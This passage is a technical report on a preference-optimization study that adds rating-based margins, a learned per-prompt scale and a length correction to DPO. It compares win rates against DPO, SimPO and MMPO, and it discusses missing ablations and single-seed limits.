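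To learn the scale, the researchers split the prompts into five groups and trained five pilot models with ordinary margins, leaving out a different group each time. They then measured each pair's gap with the pilot that had not trained on its prompt. A small network learned to predict $q$ from the prompt. The fit favours a small $q$ when the pilot's gap is wider than the margin and a large $q$ when it is narrower, so prompts on which the pilots already did well tend to get more weight. Khorasani and colleagues warn against reading $q$ as a measurement of disagreement among annotators, since it may reflect difficult tasks or faults in the pilots.

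The length correction adjusts for the way DPO's implicit reward adds up small changes over all of a response's tokens, which lets a long response reach a margin more easily than a short one. Suppose training makes every token 1% more likely. With β at 0.05, the value in these experiments, a 1,000-token response gains a reward of about 0.5 and a 100-token response gains about 0.05. The full method divides each reward by the response's number of tokens and then multiplies it by 364.5, a typical length in the data, so both responses gain about 0.18.

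The table gives win rates against DPO on 800 prompts for language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. An existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, judged the responses. The 95% intervals are about ±3.4 percentage points.

| Method | Uses ratings | 1B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margins | yes | 50.62% | 54.75% |
| Margins and learned scale | yes | 55.88% | 55.81% |
| Margins and length correction | yes | not reported | 56.56% |
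| Margins, learned scale and length correction | yes | 61.50% | 65.31% |
| Soft labels from ratings (MMPO) | yes | 49.13% | 45.75% |
| SimPO | no | 51.19% | 58.94% |

Margins alone barely raised the win rate of the 1B model and raised that of the 8B model by a little under 5 points. For the 8B model, adding only the scale or only the length correction raised the win rate by another 1 or 2 points, while adding both raised it by more than 10.

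The researchers' theory may explain this jump. They prove that, without the length correction, a prompt can get a different scale just because its responses vary more in length. Correcting for length removes that distortion and may leave a more useful scale. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the 8B model with margins and a scale but no length correction used a scale taken from the 1B pilots. The effect of the scale is easier to isolate when both models have the length correction. In a direct comparison, the full method beat the same method without a learned scale 57.69% of the time, with an interval from 54.31% to 61.00%.

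Khorasani and colleagues did not similarly test the full method without the ratings, which it uses in the final loss, in training the pilots and in fitting the scale. Giving every pair a rating of 2, or shuffling the ratings among the pairs, would test whether the 65.31% result depends on them. Without such a test, the result is evidence for the combination but little evidence of how much the ratings contribute.

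SimPO also corrects for length, but it uses the same margin for every pair and has no reference model. Without any ratings, its win rate with the 8B model was 58.94%, slightly higher than that of rating-based margins with the length correction. The ratings gave no visible advantage there, although the intervals overlap and the researchers didn't compare the two methods directly. *ResponseRank* likewise found only a small and uncertain gain from annotators' stated strengths.

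Margin matching preference optimization (MMPO) turns the ratings into soft labels. In this experiment, ratings of 1, 2 and 3 became labels of 0.900, 0.988 and 0.999, with best gaps of 2.2, 4.4 and 6.6. MMPO did no better than DPO with the 1B model and did worse than DPO with the 8B model. These labels are close to 1, so they soften the training very little. The researchers had used the 1B model to choose them from four options, and they were the least soft of the four.

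A second evaluation used GPT-4.1 as the judge and GPT-4-Turbo's answers as the opponent. The 8B model's length-controlled win rates were 21.62% with the full method, 17.83% without its learned scale, 16.39% with DPO, 15.72% with margins alone and 15.30% with SimPO. The full method therefore leads under both GPT-4.1 and the Skywork judge, while margins alone gave a small gain only under the Skywork judge.

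DPO was at least a reasonable baseline, since the model it trained won 59.44% of its comparisons with the 8B starting model. In Cho and colleagues' vote experiments, DPO made the LLaMA model much worse.

All the main results come from one random seed, and the intervals account only for the choice of test prompts. The researchers repeated three earlier versions of their method with a second seed, using the 1B model, and the win rates changed by less than 1 point. They did not repeat the full method or the version with margins alone.
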